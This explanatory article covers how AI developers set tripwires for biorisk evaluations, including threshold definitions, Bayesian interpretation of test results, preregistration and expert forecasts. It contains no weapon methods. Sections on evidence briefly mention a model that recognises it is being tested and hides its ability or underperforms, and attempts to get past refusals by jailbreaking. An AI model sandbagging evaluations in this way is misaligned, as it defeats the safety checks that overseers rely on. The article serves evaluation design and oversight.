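# Setting tripwires for biorisk evaluations of AI models before the results arrive

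## What is a tripwire in a biorisk evaluation?

Companies that develop large AI models run biorisk evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that can explain a laboratory method, find the fault in a failed experiment and plan the next one is useful to a biologist, and could be similarly useful to someone who means harm. Developers therefore need a rule for telling when the help has become dangerous. A tripwire is one such rule. The developer names a test result before running the test and commits to a stated action if that result occurs, such as holding back a release until stronger safeguards are ready.

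OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to organisations it had approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), one of the company's tests covered knowledge relevant to biological risk, with an indicative threshold of 80%, above which a score points towards the level of danger that OpenAI labels High. The model scored 78.3%, but it had refused to answer 9.4% of the questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might still extract. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which was 85.0%.

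Whether the model was over the line therefore depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-Rosalind-6. It refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment. On raw scores alone, these two versions of one model would have appeared fifteen points apart. On the adjusted figures, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed three of OpenAI's four indicative lines, and OpenAI kept it in the High class. The company added that the tests measure particular abilities and are not a full examination of a model's capacity for biological harm.

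### Words, numbers and actions

A capability threshold describes the ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's High level, for example, describes a model that gives novices real help towards a known biological or chemical threat. A description cannot be scored, so the developer needs a measurable result, called the tripwire, to stand in for it. The action is what the developer has committed to do once that result comes in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and to protect the model's weights against theft.

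The 80% line is not quite a tripwire by this definition, because OpenAI calls it indicative and a single score above it does not commit the company to any action. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

A tripwire also has to specify the test conditions. OpenAI based its score on the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts, and a different number of attempts could give a different score. Access to tools can change a score by a couple of points, which could be enough to move a model across the line. Infobae also reported that, on the day of the GPT-Rosalind-6 release, OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's published results from 61.6% to 59.2%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had run that test, and the first figure came from a run with web search switched on, while the comparison models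 had worked without it.

Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of such rules in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay release or development if the mitigations are not ready. In his worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not release or even keep the model.

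Karnofsky's case for the form is partly political. People who expect dangerous models soon can support the rule because it will bring safeguards soon, and people who expect them late or never can support it because they think it will require little beyond testing. He used "tripwire capability" for X itself, which this section calls a capability threshold. The narrower meaning, a test result with an obligation attached, is more useful to a developer who has a test score to act on.

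Because tests are imprecise, a developer can leave what Karnofsky calls a buffer by acting before the danger is clearly present. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with alert thresholds, set low enough to give warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and makes a response plan. The plan may be to raise the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant. This option is sensible when the original threshold was badly placed, but it also lets Google change the threshold after seeing the result.

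Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, described the if-then rule in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She said that if a model were reaching a critical level and the mitigations were missing, the company would not launch it. She said in July 2026 that this had not yet happened.

### A novice with a known weapon, an expert team with a new one

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to do harm, and how. Nearly all the thresholds for biology are based on two threat models. In the novice threat model, someone with little training gets help to make a weapon that specialists already know how to make. In the expert threat model, a skilled team gets help to make something new.

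Besides information, the novice lacks the tacit knowledge that much laboratory work depends on, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. The work also requires a wet lab, where people do physical experiments with biological materials. A model can supply written knowledge immediately, but it is harder to determine how far it can coach a beginner through lab work, and written tests measure this poorly. Cloud labs complicate the matter further because their machines or staff carry out experiments that customers order remotely, so a customer may need less skill and no lab of their own.

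The expert team already has the skill and the laboratory but lacks a rare kind of specialist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without a model's help, such a programme would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. A test of whether a model helps beginners is weak evidence of whether it would help this team, since the team's members could answer most of the questions themselves.

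The novice case matters because far more people have a basic scientific education than have the training to run a weapons programme, and the expert case matters because of how much harm a new weapon might do. A middle group has some real training but cannot quite manage alone. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* guesses that the first people to do harm with AI would come from this group. If that is right, a tripwire based only on complete beginners could miss the people most likely to act.

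### What the developers' thresholds say

The wording below is shortened from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's (April 2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone.

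| Threshold | The ability | Baseline in the definition | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None | Keep or improve existing protections: filters on dangerous requests, vetting for exemptions, security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
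| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before external release; security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole making of a threat through connected equipment with no human involved | None | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
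| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | External release only if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a written safety case |

CB-1, High and Google's level all describe roughly the novice case, though Google defines the actor by resources, not skill. CB-2 and the first half of OpenAI's Critical level describe the expert case. Google has no equivalent, but in April 2026 it added a lower level for models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. The second half of Critical fits neither threat model because it concerns a model that does the work itself. It is the only definition in the table that depends directly on what equipment the model can access.

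Companies revise these texts. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 on May 26 to make it track the danger more closely.

The earlier CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic applied it to a new model in April. The company conceded that, read literally, the threshold already covered that model and many others, since many models significantly help such teams with some part of their work. Anthropic held that this reading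 missed the risk it cared about, judged that the model had not passed the threshold, and said that it would probably change the text. The new version drops "significantly help" and requires that a model be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist. It also lowers the required level of damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

All three companies publish the descriptions and, with varying precision, the actions. The measurable results that would link the two are harder to find. Anthropic writes that it cannot at present specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. Google's framework includes alert thresholds but gives no numbers for them. OpenAI gives its indicative lines in the documentation for individual models. Anterola and colleagues object to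 Anthropic's approach because it leaves the judgement to the document that accompanies each model, when the policy could have settled it beforehand. The argument for Anthropic's approach is that tests go out of date quickly, and a policy tied to last year's test may hold a developer to a number that no longer means anything.

### How much help is "significant"?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that its members' frameworks share one threshold, with small variations. That threshold is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Several members also had thresholds for help given to experts, but the Forum found no full consensus on this.

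The companies' agreement is limited because every company qualifies the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum admits that none of these words has a settled definition, so each developer must judge for itself. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. A trial that could quickly detect the larger effect could not detect the smaller one.

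Tripwires also differ in how likely success must be. In the versions the Forum collected in May 2025, Amazon described a non-expert who could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta described small groups that could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. Karnofsky's example requires only a substantial chance of success. A model might give a beginner a one-in-five chance. That is far from reliable, but most people would call it substantial.

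Uplift also depends on the baseline, the success rate that the developer subtracts from the new model's. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20 complete it with the AI models already on the market, and 25 complete it with a new model. The new model adds 20 successes compared with 2021, but only 5 compared with the current market. If the next three releases each add another 5, a developer that always compares with the current market will never measure an increase of more than 5, even though the success rate has risen from 5 in 100 to 40 in 100.

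The Forum's reason for fixing the baseline to one year is that a dangerous rise in what models can do may never show up as a large step against a moving baseline. It also acknowledges that a fixed year may be too rigid as the surrounding risks change. A fixed baseline is also hard to recreate in a trial. Search engines and ordinary software now include AI, so an experimenter in 2026 has trouble limiting the comparison group to the tools of 2021.

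Companies have chosen differently, as the table shows, and Anthropic has changed how much it specifies. In May 2025 its novice threshold compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. These details were almost an experimental design, but the current CB-1 omits them all. Google's definition compares the model with a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, the company may also consider what other public models offer and how well their developers protect them.

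The Forum would use the novice threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because people who have the information may still need a laboratory and materials. It also holds that no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination would. A tripwire can fit this advice by requiring results on several tests together, or by attaching a modest action, such as a larger study, to a result on any one test.

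### The kinds of evidence, from cheap to costly

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that a developer can run on every new model. It is the cheapest instrument. SecureBio estimates that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that each later run costs a fraction of that.

In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and question the model over many turns, looking for dangerous help that a fixed list of questions would miss. Because the experts adapt to the model's answers, two teams may reach different findings, which makes the result hard to express as a number.

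In an agentic task, the model gets tools and has to carry out a piece of research over several steps, usually in a simulated environment. In its classification of biosafety evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum separates these tasks from tests of knowledge because they measure whether a model can do the work on its own.

An uplift trial compares how well people perform with the model and with a baseline such as internet search, usually assigning them to the two groups at random. In a written trial, participants answer questions or write plans, which experts mark. In a wet-lab trial, they carry out physical procedures with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. SecureBio estimates that a wet-lab trial with enough participants for a clear result costs millions of dollars, and that researchers might repeat one every year but not for every model. When it wrote, it considered only one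 completed wet-lab trial, by the research group Active Site, large enough.

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that no one can run, in which talented people without relevant expertise try to make and release an actual weapon, some with the model and some without. Each practical test is a stand-in for that experiment. Karnofsky also suggests a trial in which a human expert plays a future AI model and advises beginners by text message. The trial wouldn't measure any existing model, but it would show where beginners fail and where advice helps most, and test-writers could use the transcripts to write cheaper questions.

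SecureBio arranges the evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, evaluations of the model alone, trials in real laboratories, and actual incidents and near misses. Even an incident might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have managed without AI. SecureBio builds and runs evaluations, so it has an interest in defending the second tier, but it acknowledges that tier's weaknesses. Answers leak into training data and inflate scores. Developers have a reason to keep scores low on a test if high scores trigger burdensome duties. Poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to get the model's best performance, makes a capable model look weak.

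The cheap tests are best at rule-out, which means showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails questions that are easier than the real task, even after serious elicitation, it probably cannot do the real task either. A high score does not prove that it can, so rule-in, or showing that the model has the ability, needs a test closer to real laboratory work. A mistaken rule-out is also more serious than a false alarm, because it could end in a catastrophe rather than a delayed product. Anterola and colleagues find that most existing cheap tests measure the stages of an attack where the barrier is information, while some of the stages that depend on tacit knowledge and physical work have no agreed test.

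A wet-lab trial comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, but a negative result may only mean that the trial had too few participants, was too short or set too hard a task to detect the model's help. The result may also be out of date by the time it is published, because developers may have released stronger models.

SecureBio proposes using the expensive laboratory trials to calibrate cheaper benchmarks. Experimenters would record what participants asked the model and where its advice was inadequate, then look for benchmark questions on which models fail in the same way. If scores on those questions correlated with success in the laboratory, a developer could estimate the uplift from a new model without repeating the trial. The method would need several trials with different models before anyone could trust the correlation. Also, a participant who received bad advice might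 have failed even with good advice.

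## When is a result a meaningful update, and why settle it in advance?

A test result is evidence of danger only to the extent that a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to produce it. Here, a dangerous model is one with the ability that a capability threshold describes, and a safe model is one without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the result should change the probability that the model is dangerous. A model passes a test when it scores at or above the developer's line, so a pass in a biorisk evaluation is the worrying result.

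Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would pass. Of the 900 safe models, 180 would pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 31%, because 80 of the 260 models that pass are dangerous. A fail lowers it to about 2.7%, because 20 of the 740 models that fail are dangerous.

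The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if dangerous ÷ chance of the result if safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The odds before the test are 1 to 9. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 9. A fail has a ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or one quarter, so the odds become 1 to 36. Two people who disagree about how dangerous the model is likely to be can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how much the result should shift each person's odds.

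Now suppose the test is saturated, so that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 11%. The developer has learned almost nothing from the result, even if the score is the highest any model has achieved.

### Tests that can raise the alarm and tests that can lift it

The developer's choice of threshold determines which result is informative. The figures below are invented, and every row starts from a 10% probability of danger.

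| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Hard test | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |
| Easy test | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |

A pass on the hard test is alarming, but a fail is only weak evidence of safety, since 70% of dangerous models would also fail. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* criticizes companies for starting to set thresholds like this, so high that working virologists might not meet them. Those virologists have enough skill to do serious harm, so a model that fails the test could still be dangerous, and the developer should not treat the fail as a rule-out.

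On the easy test, by contrast, a pass is weak evidence of danger, but a fail brings the probability that the model is dangerous below 1%, and 60% of safe models would fail. A fail on the saturated test is almost as reassuring, but only 10% of safe models would fail it. If a strong model fails such a test, the developer should first check whether the model refused questions or the testers put too little effort into elicitation.

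In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same ratio to red-teaming, where testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, five unsuccessful attempts lower the odds by less than that one does. If both rates are 90%, unsuccessful attempts don't change the odds at all. Kaur therefore objects to reports that give only the rate at which attacks succeed, because the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates.

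Rare harms are a harder case. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, and supposes that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one to one in 200. A clean result, with no harmful answers at all, would then cut a 10% probability of danger to about 0.8%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same clean result cuts it only to about 7.9%. The number of prompts needed is roughly

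n = ln(1/τ) ÷ (p × (1 − r))

where p is the dangerous model's rate of harmful answers, r is the safe model's rate as a fraction of p, and τ is the factor by which the developer wants a clean result to multiply the odds. Halving the odds takes about 138 prompts when p is 1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve them once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any biological category is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. Where one is, Kaur's advice is to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

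The formula assumes that the prompts are independent trials. If a model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms throughout, that assumption fails and extra prompts add little evidence.

### When the probability is high enough to act

An update is meaningful to a developer if it changes what the developer should do, and that depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate research they obstruct, and let H be the harm they would avert if the model is dangerous. Without safeguards, the expected loss is the probability of danger multiplied by H. The developer should therefore act when

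probability of danger > C ÷ H

H covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. It leaves out attacks that would have happened without the model and attacks that would succeed despite the safeguards.

If the ratio is 20%, the developer in the worked example can begin without the safeguards, because its starting estimate of 10% is below that. A pass raises the estimate to 31% and trips the wire, while a fail leaves the decision unchanged. This is the familiar kind of tripwire, where the developer continues until a bad result stops it.

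If the ratio is 5%, the starting estimate is already too high, and the developer should have the safeguards in place before it runs the test. A pass then doesn't change what the developer does, and only a fail, which lowers the estimate to 2.7%, can allow it to remove the safeguards. A tripwire for this situation should be written as a rule-out, in which the safeguards stay on unless the model fails a stated test after serious elicitation. If the developer instead promises to add safeguards after a pass, as is usual, it will leave the model unprotected at a level of risk it has judged unacceptable.

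If the ratio is above 31% or below 2.7%, neither result would change the decision, and the developer would need a different test. The saturated test has a usable range of about 1.1% to 11%, so it could never trip a wire set at 20%, though a fail could still release a developer at 5%.

The ratio tends to be small because estimates of the harm are large. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers AI systems that enable a further 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and that also help with planning an attack. He puts the added damage, before any mitigation, at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. If safeguards cost $1 billion a year and averted all of that damage, they would be worth having at any probability of danger above 1%. If they averted half, the threshold would be 2%. In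 the worked example, a fail leaves a 2.7% probability of danger, so it would not justify going without the safeguards in either case.

These are costs and harms to society as a whole. A developer pays for the safeguards through lost sales and delayed releases, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If it counts only its own losses, it will get a higher ratio and act later than the public would want. An outsider can object to that choice only if the developer states the ratio, or at least the reasoning behind its threshold.

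### Why the likelihoods have to come first

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the same likelihoods, whether the developer writes them down before or after the test, but people do not reliably give the same likelihoods once they know the result.

One reason to settle this in advance is that after a model passes, its developer may come to feel, in hindsight, that any modern model would have passed, dangerous or not. Suppose the developer raises its estimate of the chance that a safe model passes from 20% to 70%. The probability of danger after the pass then falls from 31% to 11%, and a developer with a ratio of 20% no longer has to act. The revision might be correct, since tests do sometimes turn out to be easier than their designers thought. But the developer makes it when it is most convenient, and nobody, including the developer, can tell whether it would have made the same revision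 if the model had failed.

A team can fall into motivated reasoning even when it acts in good faith. Building a biological weapon takes many steps and no test covers them all, so a team that hopes to release a model can nearly always name a step where evidence is missing. If the team hasn't said beforehand how much evidence would be enough, it can use that gap to justify a verdict of "not dangerous" every time.

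Commercial pressure makes this worse because results usually arrive shortly before a release. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors and misjudgments. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks each developer to state how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which results would have shown its conclusion to be false, and whether it registered those results beforehand.

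Developers also run many tests, and choosing which to report after seeing the results can undo the value of each. If a developer runs five tests like the one in the worked example, and their results are independent, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of failing at least one. Reporting only that failure would make the probability of danger appear to fall from 10% to 2.7%. But almost every safe model would also fail at least one of the five, so a reader who knows that the developer picked the most favourable test should lower the estimate only to about 7%. If safeguards are worth having when the probability of danger is above 5%, the selective report would lead to their removal by mistake.

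*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model of such testing in which each test has some chance of missing a danger that is present, and the main estimate is the highest level of danger that any test suggests. In the five-test example, this rule makes a pass on any one test a fairly weak alarm, because even a safe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. Five fails would be very strong reassurance, leaving about a one in 9,000 chance of danger, but that figure holds only if the tests are independent. Poor elicitation, or a model that recognised the tests and hid its ability, would lower all five scores at once. Kaur makes the same point about combining sources of evidence: if one decision by the model governs its behaviour on every test, more tests cannot reveal more than that decision does.

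Smaller choices than which test to report can also matter. The GPT-Rosalind-6 result, for example, depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The scoring rule is part of the definition of a pass, so the likelihoods are meaningless until the developer sets that rule.

### Preregistration

Researchers in other fields address this problem with preregistration. Before they see the data, they file a dated plan that names the main outcome, the analysis and the rule for interpreting the result. They may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which findings came from the planned analysis.

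Kaur recounts that early drug approvals treated the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters including thalidomide, regulators came to require preregistered trials with enough participants to detect the effect in question. In Kaur's reading, medicine continued to trust trials but learned to limit each claim to what the trial could have detected. McCaslin and colleagues cite the later case of the painkiller Vioxx. They say its maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug came off the market. Preregistration alone does not prevent concealment, but it gives outsiders a document to compare with the published results.

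The Active Site trial shows how registering a main outcome in advance affects the way a result is read. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had the internet alone. Its registered main outcome was completion of three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

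The same data contain more alarming figures. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks, against 62.5% of those without. The researchers later fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If they had not registered in advance which outcome would count as the main result, a developer could have cited one accurate figure as proof that models do not help, and a critic could have cited another as proof that they do.

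Registration could not make that main result informative. So few people in either group finished all three tasks that a moderately helpful model could easily have produced the same outcome, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A developer that had made this outcome its tripwire would have had a registered test that was unlikely to trip even if the model were moderately helpful. The plan should therefore include the likelihoods as well as the outcome, since writing them down would expose this weakness before anyone had paid for the trial.

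Several recent proposals adapt the practice to AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers report their main outcome, their decision rule, and the history of their pilot runs, including how many versions of a prompt they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but readers need to know about it because researchers can easily run many trials on AI systems without mentioning them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting standard, starts at an earlier stage, with whether the evaluation's designers published a verifiable plan before they built it, including how they would select and exclude tasks.

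*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that a plan can cover models that do not yet exist. The paper is about p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers developed their protocol on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, the 11 configurations, the exclusion rules, the thresholds and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then applied the protocol to six models released later. An AI developer could similarly use its current models to learn how a test behaves, then set its tripwire before it has a score from the next model.

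Developers who test AI models for biorisk have a reason for secrecy that most researchers lack, because the details of a test may be hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. They also recommend that the report include a statement from that body. The same body could hold a dated copy of the tripwire.

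### Asking experts before the result is in

A developer that does not trust its own likelihoods can ask other people how a given result would change their estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research.

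In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen results, assuming that AI models had achieved that result in tests in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at first and 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some of the other results raised the estimate by a similar amount.

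The institute also asked about countermeasures. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. An estimate like this helps to estimate H in the decision rule, because it covers what safeguards would avert. It cannot isolate the developer's share, since it combines the companies' protections with a screening law they do not control.

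The experts had been asked about a result that AI models had already reached. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the size of the increase led the researchers to test human virologists for comparison, and that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team as of April 2025. The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030. The institute thought it likely that models had also reached a second stated result, on long written questions about biological threats.

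The study is good evidence for deciding in advance what counts as a meaningful update. If the researchers had asked only after o3's score was public, respondents could have called the result unsurprising and the test too easy. Because the researchers asked earlier, the respondents' answers are on record, along with the size of their mistake about timing. That mistake also shows how risky it is to set a tripwire by intuition about how far off it is. A developer should run its current models on a test before adopting a tripwire. Otherwise, those models may already have crossed it before anyone has agreed how to respond.

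Nobody had agreed what to do in this case, because the study recorded only how people expected their beliefs to change. It is uncertain whether their beliefs did change. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that this group's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. If the group had reasoned like the earlier experts, its starting estimate should have been nearer 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because the later group may have allowed for safeguards that companies had since introduced. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people update their beliefs as they predict they will.

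The original 1.5% also has weaknesses as a guide. Most respondents thought models were years away from matching the virologists, so imagining it by early 2026 meant imagining faster AI progress in general. Part of the increase may reflect that faster progress and not the test. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Success on a set of troubleshooting questions raised the estimate to 1.5%, but AI that had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, which is much more direct evidence of danger, raised it only to 1.25%.

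The later survey came closer to a registered tripwire. Its 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial and stated how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the three core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, the second by a factor of about five. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

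Respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and the luck to avoid being caught. A developer that treated a fivefold uplift as a fivefold increase in danger would update more than these forecasters thought justified.

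### Objections to committing in advance

Nobody knows the likelihoods, because measuring how often dangerous models pass a test would require a collection of models known to be dangerous, and no one has one. SecureBio accepts that the link between test scores and real harm is poorly understood, and thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to predict the score at which a model's usefulness would suddenly jump. Coding agents spread very quickly once they became good enough for ordinary work, though their test scores had been rising steadily. Biology could have a similar jump at a point that no one has identified.

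However, a developer that waits to interpret the result needs the same unknown likelihoods. If it says that a pass is no cause for concern, it is assuming that safe models pass often, whether or not it writes the assumption down. The developer can also use ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose the starting probability of danger is between 5% and 20%, and a dangerous model is two to eight times as likely to pass as a safe one. After a pass, the probability of danger is between about 10% and 67%. If the ratio of cost to harm is 5%, the developer should act anywhere in that range, and better numbers would not change the decision. If the ratio is 20%, the developer should act at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so it knows before testing that it needs a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

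False precision is a related worry. Righetti estimates that the AI abilities he describes would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it, so they overlap. The range for expected deaths per year after the change is even wider, from 1,200 to 305,000, which makes the ratio of cost to harm uncertain too. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his analysis gave similar medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, but they may have anchored on his figures.

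Righetti answers that numbers make the uncertainty visible and show which assumptions people disagree about, while vague language hides both. This is a good reason to publish the ranges, but a weaker reason to base a tripwire on a single figure such as 31%. Before committing to a tripwire, a developer should check whether changing the inputs would change its decision.

Lists of results are also incomplete. A model may show a dangerous ability that no test on the list was designed to find, and a team that has promised to act on certain results may come to believe that nothing else requires action. The developer should therefore have to act if a tripwire is crossed, but remain free to act on any other evidence. Motivated reasoning can still affect how the developer treats evidence the list doesn't cover, but no more than it would without a list.

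Commitments can also become outdated as tests saturate, which is part of the case for Anthropic's move away from specifying its evaluations in advance. A fixed threshold also gives a developer more incentive to keep scores low, which makes a dangerous model less likely to reach it.

Recording likelihoods in advance helps a developer notice when a test has gone stale. If it recorded that it expects 20% of safe models to pass, but models it has other good reasons to consider safe begin to pass routinely, it can report the problem with the test before the next model arrives. Without a recorded expectation, the same finding would look like an excuse. The commitment therefore needs rules for revising it, and the developer should apply them between models, when it has no result to explain away.

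## How can a tripwire be worked out from the harm it guards against?

A tripwire is of little use if its test has no clear connection to the harm. A developer can make that connection by first deciding how much damage would be unacceptable, then working out what ability a model would need to make that damage likely, and finally looking for a test of that ability.

### Karnofsky's five criteria

By late 2024, most capability thresholds had come from company policies, with little explanation of how the companies had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested five criteria that an ability should meet before a developer builds a tripwire around it:

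- The ability fits a plausible threat model. A widely released model that had it, without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
- Bringing the risk down might take safeguards that are hard to build.
- Without those safeguards, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
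- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval, which is Karnofsky's term for the hardest test of the ability that someone could in principle run and use for decisions.
- A model might acquire the ability fairly soon.

The criterion about hard safeguards excludes risks that a developer can easily remove. The developer should remove those risks as soon as they look at all plausible, without waiting for a test result. Reliable refusals and strong security for the weights both take a long time to prepare, so a developer has to plan them well before a model makes them necessary.

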